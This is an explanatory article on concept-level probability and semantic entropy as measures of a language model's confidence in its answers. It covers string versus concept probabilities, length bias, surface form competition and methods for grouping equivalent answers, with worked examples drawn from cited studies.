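# Concept-level probability as a measure of confidence in language model answers

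## What is the probability of an answer, as opposed to the probability of a string?

Concept-level probability measures how likely a language model is to give a particular answer, however it words it. A language model assigns a probability to each exact string of text it could produce, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" have separate probabilities even though they give the same answer when someone asks for the capital of France. The concept-level probability of Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that give that answer. Researchers use this number mostly as a confidence score, to help decide when to rely on an answer and when to check or withhold it.

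Asking the model for a percentage is different from measuring concept-level probability. The percentage is part of the text the model generates, while concept-level probability comes from the distribution that produces the text. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, points out that a stated figure such as 70% may reflect rounding or conventions of following instructions.

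### Tokens and strings

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is often three or four characters long, though very common sequences tend to get their own token (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token comes next. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", the model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of others. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities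 before each draw. Values below 1 concentrate them on the most likely tokens, values above 1 make them more even, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The probability of a whole string is the product of these steps. Write x for the prompt and s for a reply that consists of the tokens s₁ to sₙ. Then

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × p(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁, x) × p(end | s, x)

The sequence probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of France, gives 0.5 to "It" as the first token, then 0.8 to "'s", 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.9 to the end token. The sequence probability of "It's Paris" is then 0.324. The end token is easy to forget, but without it the product is 0.36, which is the probability that a reply begins with "It's Paris". The difference, 0.036, is the probability of longer replies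 that start the same way, such as "It's Paris, of course".

The probability of a token sequence is not quite the probability of the text a reader sees, because several token sequences can decode to the same characters. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) explains that the probability of a line of text is therefore a sum over all the token sequences that produce it. In the paper's example with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the correction is tiny. The usual tokenization of "Hello, world" has a weight of 0.98, and an alternative has a weight of about 0.00002. Concept probability extends the sum to different strings that express the same answer, where the amounts added are much larger.

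### From strings to concepts

*Surface Form Competition* (2021) pointed out that many strings can represent one idea equally well, and that giving probability to a string that represents an option is not equivalent to selecting the concept behind it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned this distinction into a definition based on the relation "means the same as" between strings. Every string means the same as itself. If a means the same as b, then b means the same as a, and if b also means the same as c, then a means the same as c. These properties make it an equivalence relation, so it divides the strings into classes that do not overlap, and each class is defined as a concept.

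Which strings belong to the same concept depends on the question. "Paris" by itself is not a statement and implies nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it and the full sentence "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other, so they belong to the same concept. As a reply to a question about where somebody was born, the same word would belong to a different concept. It is hard in practice for a computer to recognise when two strings mean the same thing, but the definition only requires that some rule settle it.

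The concept probability is then

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), with the sum running over all strings s in the concept c.

The probability of an answer is the chance that the model, run once on the prompt x, produces some string with that meaning. It is the sum of the probabilities of all such strings, just as the chance that a die shows an even number is the sum of the chances of 2, 4 and 6. The probabilities can be added because one run yields exactly one complete reply, so two different replies can never both occur. A complete reply includes the end token. Without it, "Paris" and "Paris, France" would overlap, since every run that produces the second also produces the first along the way. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) includes a short proof that the total probability of any set of strings in which none is the beginning of another cannot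 exceed 1. Complete replies with their end tokens form such a set.

If every possible reply falls into some concept, and the model always finishes its reply, the concept probabilities add up to exactly 1. The concepts then have to include refusals, admissions of ignorance and nonsense as well as proper answers. Dixon's running example shows this. A model reads a patient's record and gives .45 to "urgent review", .15 to "immediate escalation", .25 to "routine follow-up", .10 to "insufficient information" and .05 to everything else. The first two express the same assessment, so the concept "urgent" has probability .60. Dixon then imagines a prompt with the same information in other words, under which the two phrases get .20 and .40. The most probable phrase changes and the concept stays at .60. (The figures are hypothetical, and real models need not be so steady.)

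The probability of an answer is the probability that the model will give it, not that it is correct. A concept probability of 0.9 for Paris means that, with the same prompt and sampling settings, the model would answer Paris in nine runs out of ten on average. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, call the probability of the most likely answer "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity", and add that it can equal 1 while the model is wrong every time. Whether agreement is also good evidence of correctness has to be tested empirically.

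Nobody computes the sum in full, because there are too many possible outputs. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, note that modern vocabularies hold well over 100,000 tokens and that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of length ten. Researchers instead estimate the sum by running the model several times on the same prompt, sorting the replies into concepts and counting the replies in each.

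### The Paris example

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the definition with a model with only three possible replies to the question about France. It gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The most probable string has probability 0.5, which suggests low confidence. But the first two strings mean the same thing, so the concept Paris has probability 0.9 and the concept London has probability 0.1.

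They compare this with a second model that gives "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The three probabilities are the same as the first model's, so any measure that uses only string probabilities must treat the two models alike. But the second model's probability is divided among different answers, so its probability for Paris is still 0.5.

Kuhn and colleagues were after a single number for how divided a model is, and they used entropy, the standard measure of spread in information theory. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the three strings it comes to 0.94 nats in both models. After the merger of the two Paris strings in the first model, the calculation is

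−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33 nats

and in the second model, where nothing merges, it remains 0.94. The drop of 0.62 nats has an exact meaning. Entropy over strings always equals entropy over concepts plus the average entropy of the wording within each concept. Here the wording is undecided only within Paris, where the split is 5 to 4. Such a split has an entropy of 0.687 nats, and since the model gives this answer nine times in ten, it contributes 0.9 × 0.687 = 0.62. Grouping removes the model's indecision about phrasing and leaves its indecision about the answer.

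### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The entropy over concepts has the name semantic entropy:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), with the sum running over all concepts c.

It is a function of the concept probabilities, but it is not a probability, and it describes the question as a whole. Each concept probability belongs to one answer. In the first Paris model, for example, London's is 0.1. The top-concept confidence is the largest concept probability, here 0.9, and it serves as the model's confidence on the question. If a system shows its user an answer other than the most probable one, the top-concept confidence is not the confidence in that answer and should not be shown with it.

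Top-concept confidence and semantic entropy often move together, but neither determines the other. Take three questions on which a model has the following concept probabilities:

| Question | Concept probabilities | Top-concept confidence | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

A and B have the same top-concept confidence, but B has nearly twice the entropy because its remaining 0.4 probability is spread over four answers. The model is surer on B than on C when measured by top-concept confidence, but the order reverses when measured by entropy.

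Entropy and top-concept confidence disagree because they correspond to different scoring rules, which are penalties applied to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. Aichberger and colleagues derive both kinds of summary this way for strings, taking the outcome to be a fresh draw from the model itself, and the algebra is the same for concepts. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, the expected penalty is the entropy. If the penalty is 1 when the outcome differs from the forecast's most probable one and 0 otherwise, the expected penalty is one minus the top probability. Entropy therefore depends on the whole distribution, while top-concept confidence depends only on how often a draw would match the most probable concept.

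The top-concept probability is practical as a confidence score because it lies between 0 and 1 and researchers can compare it directly with a rate of correct answers. An entropy of 0.67 nats can't be read as a success rate until someone fits a conversion. Researchers check confidence scores for calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the score matches the observed share of correct answers, so about 70% of answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Discrimination means that the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

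Neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point in criticizing earlier work that looked only at discrimination. If a model gets 70% of the questions on a test right, a score of 0.7 on every question is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the errors.

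Concept probability is defined the same way for base models and instruction-tuned models, but how well it matches accuracy can differ a good deal between them. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning or data on people's preferences.

### From shared meaning to any grouping rule

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues called the summed probability the semantic likelihood and used it only to compute the entropy. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues kept the formula and added a version for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. This version uses the share of sampled replies that fall into a concept as an estimate of the concept's probability. Lamb and colleagues, who hold that there is no unique way to define a distribution over meanings, compared seven ways of scoring concepts,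 including the simple share of samples. Most of the others weight the replies by some function of their likelihood, so the results no longer estimate p(c | x) as defined above, though they may still be useful scores.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formulation. It replaces the relation "means the same as" with a function B, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns one of a finite number of labels. The probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that B assigns to it, and the model's confidence is the largest of these sums. This changes little formally, since any such function defines an equivalence relation in which two replies are equivalent when they get the same label, but the labels no longer need to depend on meaning. B may extract the final number from a solution to a mathematics problem,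 or the chosen letter from a multiple-choice answer. It could even sort replies by their first letter, and one could still ask whether the model is calibrated. The choice of B matters for their theory because a model may be calibrated under one function and not under another.

It also means a concept probability is incomplete without its rule. If B checks only whether the reply names a European capital, then the first Paris model, which gives 0.9 to Paris and 0.1 to London, has a confidence of 1.

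Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, use the task to define which answer a string expresses. When a language model grades texts for harmfulness, they map the reply "Very harmful, so five" to the number 5. Unlike bare concepts, numbers have distances between them, so the most probable grade may be a poor choice of answer. If grade 1 has probability 0.4 and grades 4 and 5 have probability 0.3 each, grade 1 is the most probable, but grade 4 has the smallest expected absolute error.

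Dixon distinguishes more sharply between the summed probability and the probability that the answer is true. In the clinical example, the probabilities of the words for "urgent" add up to .60, but the probability that the patient's state is urgent, given the record, may be .51. On this view, "words are measurements, not scientific states", and getting from the first figure to the second takes a separate calibration step, which must be validated on cases that weren't used to fit it.

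## Why is the probability of a string a poor measure of confidence?

The sequence probability of a reply takes little extra computation to use as a confidence score, because the model already computes it while generating the reply. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) describes it as the most commonly used score of its kind. The paper also notes that it measures how probable the reply is as a continuation of the prompt, according to the training data. That depends on the wording as well as the answer, so sequence probability has two defects as a measure of confidence. An answer's probability is split among its possible wordings, and long replies get lower probabilities than short ones even when the model is just as sure of the answer.

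### Many wordings

In a hypothetical example, a model is asked for the most populous country in North America. It gives "United States" probability 0.25, "USA" 0.20, "United States of America" 0.15, "Mexico" 0.30, and all other answers 0.10. "Mexico" is the most probable string, but the model would name the United States in six runs out of ten, because the three strings for that country have a combined probability of 0.60. Even if a system showed one of these correct strings, its string probability would be at most 0.25, less than half the concept probability.

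The size of the error depends on how many ways an answer can be worded. The number 7 has few natural wordings, so its most probable string can hold nearly all of the concept's probability. A system that accepts only answers above a fixed sequence probability will therefore tend to favour answers with one standard form.

A good model need not give every wording of an answer the same probability, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues. Paraphrases are often similar but not identical in meaning, and they carry different amounts of information, so there is no theoretical reason to expect their probabilities to be similar. A model that gives "U.S. of A." a much lower probability than "United States" is predicting text correctly, because people write "U.S. of A." far less often. But neither probability measures the model's confidence in the answer.

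### Long replies

The probability of a sequence is a product of numbers no greater than 1, so it tends to shrink as tokens are added. If a model gives every token of its reply a probability of 0.95, a reply of two tokens has probability 0.90, a reply of twenty tokens 0.36 and a reply of a hundred tokens 0.006, even though the model was equally confident at every step. A longer complete reply can still be more probable than a shorter one. For example, "It's Paris" is more probable than a reply that stops after "It", because a model is unlikely to end a reply there.

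The remaining 0.64 of the probability belongs to replies that use a different token at one or more of the twenty steps, and much of it may go to replies that give the same answer in other words. The sequence probability is 0.36 however the rest is divided. But the probability of the concept is about 0.94 if nine tenths of the rest goes to replies that give the same answer, and only 0.36 if all of it goes to replies with different answers.

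Some tokens barely affect whether an answer is right. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model asked what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. Its reply repeats the date and adds that Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon with him. Each extra detail multiplies the sequence probability by a factor below 1 but hardly changes how likely the reply is to be correct.

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, translate sentences from German into English, and fitted a straight line to the model's confidence against output length. Confidence based on sequence probability fell as translations got longer, but translation quality stayed roughly level by three automatic measures. On school mathematics problems, however, longer solutions were wrong more often, so a correction that removes all dependence on length would also discard useful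 information.

The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean. In the example above, this gives 0.95 for all three replies. On the translations, however, Vashurin and colleagues found that it reversed the bias, so longer outputs appeared more certain. The normalised score also no longer measures how often the model would give the reply.

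The probability of a string depends on its length, and an evaluation can hide this flaw if its measure of correctness also depends on length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that many automatic measures of correctness do, which can make sequence probability appear to perform better than it does. Reply length alone, used as a confidence score, was competitive when the measure of correctness compared words or embeddings (numerical representations of text), but came last when another language model judged the answers.

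### Surface form competition

The first close studies of how models split probability among different wordings used multiple-choice tests. The standard way to give a base model such a test is to compute the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and take the highest. In 2021, *Surface Form Competition* named the problem with this method after its title. In its main example, the question is what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense. But a model that identifies the right concept will put much of its probability on "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are not among the options. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so it can get less probability than "Puddle".

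When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA" among the options, it gave "Canada" the higher probability.

The paper's correction divides the probability of each option by its prior probability, meaning the probability it has without the question:

score(s) = p(s | question) / p(s | neutral prompt)

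The neutral prompt is a short phrase that fits the task, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has probability 0.0004 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral prompt, while "Puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0001. "Puddle" is five times as probable as "Whirlpool bath" after the question. But "Whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score, because it is 400 times as probable after the question as after the neutral prompt, compared with 20 times for "Puddle".

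With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath example. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of school science questions. Depending on the size of the model, the correction was best or tied for best on 62.5% to about 87% of the datasets.

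The paper used COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, to test whether the effect that the correction removed was really competition between wordings. One question is whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. The usual method computes the probability of each reason after "The bar closed because". The reversed method computes the probability of "the bar closed" after each reason, so the scored string is the same for both options and no wordings compete. In the usual direction, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20, a factor of about 55 if the logarithms are natural. In the reversed direction, the score stayed at about −12.

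The paper concludes that competition was the main cause of the lower scores, but its accuracy figures support this only weakly. Averaged over the eight models, uncorrected scoring was 71.9% accurate in the usual direction and 72.7% in the reversed one, while corrected scoring was 74.8% accurate in the usual direction. Removing the competition by reversing the questions raised accuracy about a quarter as much as the correction did. The reversed questions' less natural phrasing, which the paper mentions, may account for some of the difference.

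A more basic problem is that the corrected score isn't a probability, because the ratio can exceed 1, as both ratios do in the example. It measures how much the question raised the probability of a string, so a user can't read it as the chance that the answer is right.

### When competition can change the choice

A reply came in 2023. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* defines the amount of competition as the probability of all synonyms of the options, less the probability of the options themselves. Nobody can list all the synonyms, but their total cannot exceed the probability that falls outside the options. This gives a simple condition. Let M be the total probability of the listed options, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities of the top two. Competition cannot change which option wins if

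1 − M < p₁ − p₂

Suppose a model gives the string "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is spread over other strings. Even if all of those were synonyms of "puddle", the concept of a puddle would total only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still rank first. If the two probabilities were instead 0.45 and 0.30, the other strings would hold 0.25, which is more than the gap of 0.15. The concept of a puddle could then rank first if enough of that 0.25 belonged to its synonyms.

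The paper then raised M directly in six models, three base models and three with further training, by listing the options in the prompt and adding worked examples. A single example with lettered options brought M close to 1 for all six. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices. But higher M did not always mean higher accuracy. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the rank correlation between M and accuracy across prompts was 0.98 or higher for the two strongest models and −0.84 for two of the base models. The prior correction helped when the prompt left out the options, and generally hurt the two strongest models.

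One reason is that M, the total probability on the answer options, mostly reflects whether the model has picked up the format. When the prompt contained the options but no question, the models still put 67% of their probability on the options on average, though their accuracy was little better than guessing.

These results concern which option the model chooses, but a confidence score must also reflect how probable that option is. In the example with 0.55 and 0.35, competition cannot change the choice, but the concept "whirlpool bath" could have any probability from 0.55 to 0.65. Listing the options narrows that range, but an open question has no options to list.

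Newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) reworded the correct options in ARC Easy, kept the wording to which the model gave the highest probability, and left the wrong options alone. The accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model rose by about 8 percentage points. Rewording only the wrong options lowered it by about 12. Part of this effect is guaranteed, because the best of several wordings can never score below the original. Stronger evidence comes from two models trained on the same texts, one in English and the other in Spanish translation. The English model led by 5.3 points with plain sequence probability, by 8.0 after length normalisation per token and by 4.4 after a prior correction. When the models wrote out their answers instead, the difference was 0.1 points.

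Janeiro and colleagues propose to score each option by its most probable paraphrase. They reject averages and sums because, they argue, these would test whether a model gives high probability to every phrasing. That is true of an average, but a sum is high whenever one wording is highly probable. Taking the maximum also doesn't correct for the division of an answer's probability among its wordings. In the North American example, it would still choose Mexico, because no single wording of the right answer reaches 0.30.

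### Right concept, wrong answer

If a model's probability for one answer can be spread over several wordings, the model might give a wrong answer while most of its probability is on the right one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases using short factual questions from the TriviaQA and NQ-Open datasets. Their models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Instruction-tuned models usually answer such questions without preamble, so the first token largely determines which answer they give.

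For each question, Yeom and colleagues took all the accepted names of the right answer, varied the capitals and leading spaces, and collected the first token of each version. If S is this set of tokens, usually 12 to 20 of them, the first-token concept mass is

m = Σ p(v | x), with the sum running over all tokens v in S.

In the leading example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives it a total probability of 0.501, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". The token "Mos", the start of "Moscow", has 0.312. Greedy decoding compares single tokens, so it picks "Mos" even though the right answer has a higher total.

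A wrong answer counts as a commitment failure if m was at least 0.2. Across nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of wrong answers. The share grew with model size. In the Llama family, it rose from 401 of 2,559 wrong answers in the smallest model to 780 of 1,659 in the largest. The cut-off of 0.2 is arbitrary, but the share also grew with size at cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4.

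The breakdown supports a much smaller claim than the headline figure, which suggests that models often have the right answer and fail to say it. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the first token matched an accepted name and the answer went wrong afterwards. For example, the right answer might be Adam Smith, and the model writes "Adam Levine". The measure counts all the mass on "Adam" towards Adam Smith, although that mass includes every other Adam. If a model gives "Adam" 0.6, then "Levine" 0.9 and "Smith" 0.05, the first-token mass for Adam Smith is 0.6, but the probability of the model writing "Adam Smith" is 0.03. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that in these cases their measure cannot separate belief in the right answer from commitment to another phrase with the same beginning.

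The scoring could also mark correct answers as wrong, because an answer had to match an accepted name as a string. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77% and 83% of the answers that went wrong after the first token still matched an accepted name in their second token. Some of these may be correct answers under names that the datasets don't list.

In the remaining cases, the first token itself began a rival answer. These cases made up 1,137 of about 20,000 wrong answers from the nine models, or roughly 6%, and between 2.9% and 10.2% for individual models. The cathedral example is not typical even of these cases, because its right answer had more total probability than the rival. In all nine models, the median rival token had more probability than all the first tokens of the right answer together, from 1.13 times as much in the smallest models to 1.65 times in the 72-billion-parameter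 Qwen model. So adding up the wordings would not have changed the outcome in most of these cases.

Yeom and colleagues also compared 128 such failures in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with 840 correct answers whose mass was at least 0.2. The most probable token for the right concept had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. Their abstract describes the groups as having matched support and differing in how the probability is distributed, but their appendix shows that total mass also differed, at about 0.26 and 0.79. The failures mostly had less probability on the right answer, and that probability was seldom scattered across several tokens.

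In a direct test, also in the appendix, grouping equivalent tokens before choosing the first token corrected 5.7% and 6.7% of the rival-token failures in the two largest base models. It corrected 2.4% and 1.8% in their instruction-tuned versions, or about four and two questions out of 3,000. Splitting probability among wordings is therefore a real cause of wrong answers in small models and base models, but a minor one in large instruction-tuned models, at least for the first token of short answers.

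The first-token mass separates the questions a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.94 for the nine models. But you can only compute it if you already know the right answer. Yeom and colleagues describe it as a tool for analysis, not a detector that a system could use. Top-concept confidence can be computed without knowing the right answer because it uses whichever concept is most probable.

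### Across questions and within one question

Despite these defects, sequence probability is still useful. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested how it relates to correctness on six benchmarks, using Qwen and Olmo models with up to 8 billion parameters and eight methods of generating text. They found that the relationship depends on what one compares.

Within a dataset, replies with higher probability were usually correct more often. The relation was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and weaker but mostly positive on tests of science, medicine, general knowledge and programming. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions, base models' more probable replies were correct less often. Length normalisation changed the rank correlations little. The relation was weaker where models were less accurate, so sequence probability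 is least informative on the tasks where a warning would be most useful.

Some of the correlations look stronger than they are for individual replies, because Zenn and Geiping sorted the replies into ten groups by probability and correlated the group averages. Averaging smooths out most of the variation between replies. Rank correlations over the individual replies showed the same pattern but were less extreme.

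Within a single question, the relation mostly disappeared. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 replies to each question and correlated the replies' probabilities with their correctness. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where they were positive on average. Sequence probability plausibly reflects how hard a question is, which makes it useful for comparing answers to different questions. Replies to the same question share its difficulty, so their probabilities differ largely because of phrasing, length and the course of the reasoning. The test may also understate the relation somewhat, because Zenn and Geiping sampled the replies at a temperature of 0.25, which makes them more alike.

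Changing the generation method or its settings often produced more probable replies, but accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on the model and the dataset.

The difference matters when a system chooses among several replies to one question. One common method extracts the final answer from each reply and takes a majority vote. Zenn and Geiping compared a plain vote, in which every reply counts once, with a vote weighted by sequence probability. The plain vote did better for replies sampled at low temperature. Weighting makes the result depend on the wording and length of the solutions as well as on how often each answer appears.

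## How is it decided that two answers express the same concept?

A majority vote over final answers is simple in mathematics because a program can extract the numbers and check whether they are equal. Most questions have answers in words, so someone has to choose a rule for grouping differently worded answers into concepts.

### Entailment in both directions

Under the best-known rule, from Kuhn and colleagues, two answers express the same concept if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Paris is the capital and largest city of France" entails "Paris is the capital of France", but the shorter statement doesn't entail the longer one, so they express different concepts.

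Kuhn and colleagues leave the test to DeBERTa-large, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Their version had further training on pairs of sentences, so that it labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither of the two). The procedure runs as follows:

1. Put the question in front of each sampled reply, so that "Paris" becomes "What is the capital of France? Paris".
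2. Open a group with the first reply.
3. Compare the next reply with the first member of each existing group, running the classifier once in each direction.
4. If both runs return "entailment", add the reply to that group.
5. If no group matches, open a new group with the reply.
6. Repeat from step 3 until no replies remain.

Suppose the replies are "Paris", "It's Paris", "London" and "The capital is Paris". The second reply matches "Paris" and joins its group. "London" doesn't match, so it starts a new group. The fourth reply matches "Paris", so it isn't compared with the others. This takes three comparisons, although four replies form six pairs. Ten replies need 45 comparisons if they all differ and nine if they all agree. One comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main models, because the classifier is much smaller.

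A language model can replace the entailment classifier. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first answer entails the second. They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, also used a language model to judge equivalence. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) still uses the step-by-step procedure, with a newer DeBERTa model.

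### How often the classifier is wrong

To check their classifier, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two datasets. It was right on 92.7% for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a given passage. (Their appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA.)

These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many of the labelled pairs matched. The procedure sorted ten answers to a CoQA question into fewer than two groups on average, so most pairs probably matched, and a rule that always returned "same" would also have scored well.

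Small error rates also add up over a set of replies. Suppose ten replies all mean the same thing, and the classifier misses 7% of true matches, independently each time. The chance that it matches all nine later replies to the first is 0.93⁹, or about 0.52. In nearly half of cases, it puts at least one reply in the wrong group, and the estimated confidence falls from 1 to 0.9 or lower.

The classifier's accuracy also depends on what the main model writes. At a temperature of 1.5, many of the main model's answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 100 of the classifier's decisions at that setting and found only 61% correct.

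### Strings, short answers and embeddings

For numbers, comparing strings is usually enough once a program has removed differences that don't matter. Nakkiran and colleagues extract the final answer from a mathematics solution, convert it to lower case, remove the spaces and standardise the notation for formulas. Two answers belong to the same concept if the resulting strings are identical. Such a rule wrongly separates 0.5 from 1/2 unless its designer thought of that case.

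When models answer in full sentences, Nakkiran and colleagues first have another language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, extract a short answer, which they call the canonical form. In mathematics they can compare these short answers directly. On trivia questions, "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" would count as different if compared directly, so Qwen3-14B-Instruct also judges which short answers are equivalent.

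Extraction labels each reply independently of the others, as the definition of a concept requires. Pairwise judgement does not meet this requirement, because a reply's group can depend on which other replies are in the sample.

A language model can also group all the replies in one call. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs the model to return a list of group numbers, one per reply, and to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" goes in the same group as the plain statement. Ignoring hedging is reasonable if the aim is to find out which city the replies name, but it discards the doubt they express, so ten hesitant replies produce the same confidence as ten firm ones.

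One method groups answers whose embeddings lie within some distance of each other, which avoids explicit judgements of meaning. But this distance measures similarity, and similar answers may not be equivalent. "The service launched in 1998" and "The service launched in 1999" are similar sentences, but they give incompatible answers.

### Agreement with human groupings

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods with a person's groupings. They used GPT-4-turbo to help write 131 questions, such as "Name a continent on Earth", that each have more than one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

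They used three measures of agreement, all with a maximum of 1. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of answers that the method and the annotator both put together or both keep apart. The Fowlkes–Mallows index uses only the pairs that at least one of them puts together. It equals a / √(m × h), where a is the number of pairs that both put together, m is the number that the method puts together and h is the number that the annotator puts together. Normalised mutual information measures how much information one grouping gives about the other. The table gives the averages for questions where the annotator found more than one meaning.

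| Grouping method | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment, DeBERTaV3 classifier | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
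| Embeddings, no fixed distance | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Each of the top four methods is close to the best on at least two measures, so the table gives little reason to prefer entailment to well-tuned embeddings. But embeddings are risky because they depend on tuning. Mutual information falls from 0.71 to 0.27 as the distance rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and finding a good distance takes labelled examples. The Fowlkes–Mallows index barely reflects this problem, because it penalises excessive merging only lightly. A method that put every answer in one group would still score √0.5, or 0.71, if half of the pairs really matched.

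Even the best methods disagreed with the annotator on about 15% of pairs. A second annotator might also have disagreed with the first, but there was only one, so we can't tell how much of the 15% is error. McCabe and colleagues chose the DeBERTaV3 classifier for their main experiments because it was cheaper than GPT-4o-mini and about as good. They gave it only the answers, without the question.

A rule that captures meaning better does not necessarily give a more useful confidence score. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which uses agreement across prompts and models to audit decisions, compared string matching with a small entailment classifier on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100. Of 200 merged pairs that were checked, 8% were clearly wrong. Wrong merges could plausibly explain the drop, though the paper did not test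 this. Short answers can be worded in only a few ways, so string matching misses few matches, and it almost never merges two different answers.

### The choice of rule

Which strings count as one answer depends on what the person asking wants to know, not on the model's probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which their own rule was too strict. The question is when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two of the three sampled answers in their table give the date as 1 October 1998, and the third gives only the year, 1998.

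The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the two-way test fails and the rule puts the answers in separate groups. The semantic entropy was high enough to flag the answer as a likely confabulation, which is Farquhar and colleagues' term for an arbitrary wrong answer. Entropy computed from the strings alone did not flag it. They say the difference between the day and the year is probably irrelevant here.

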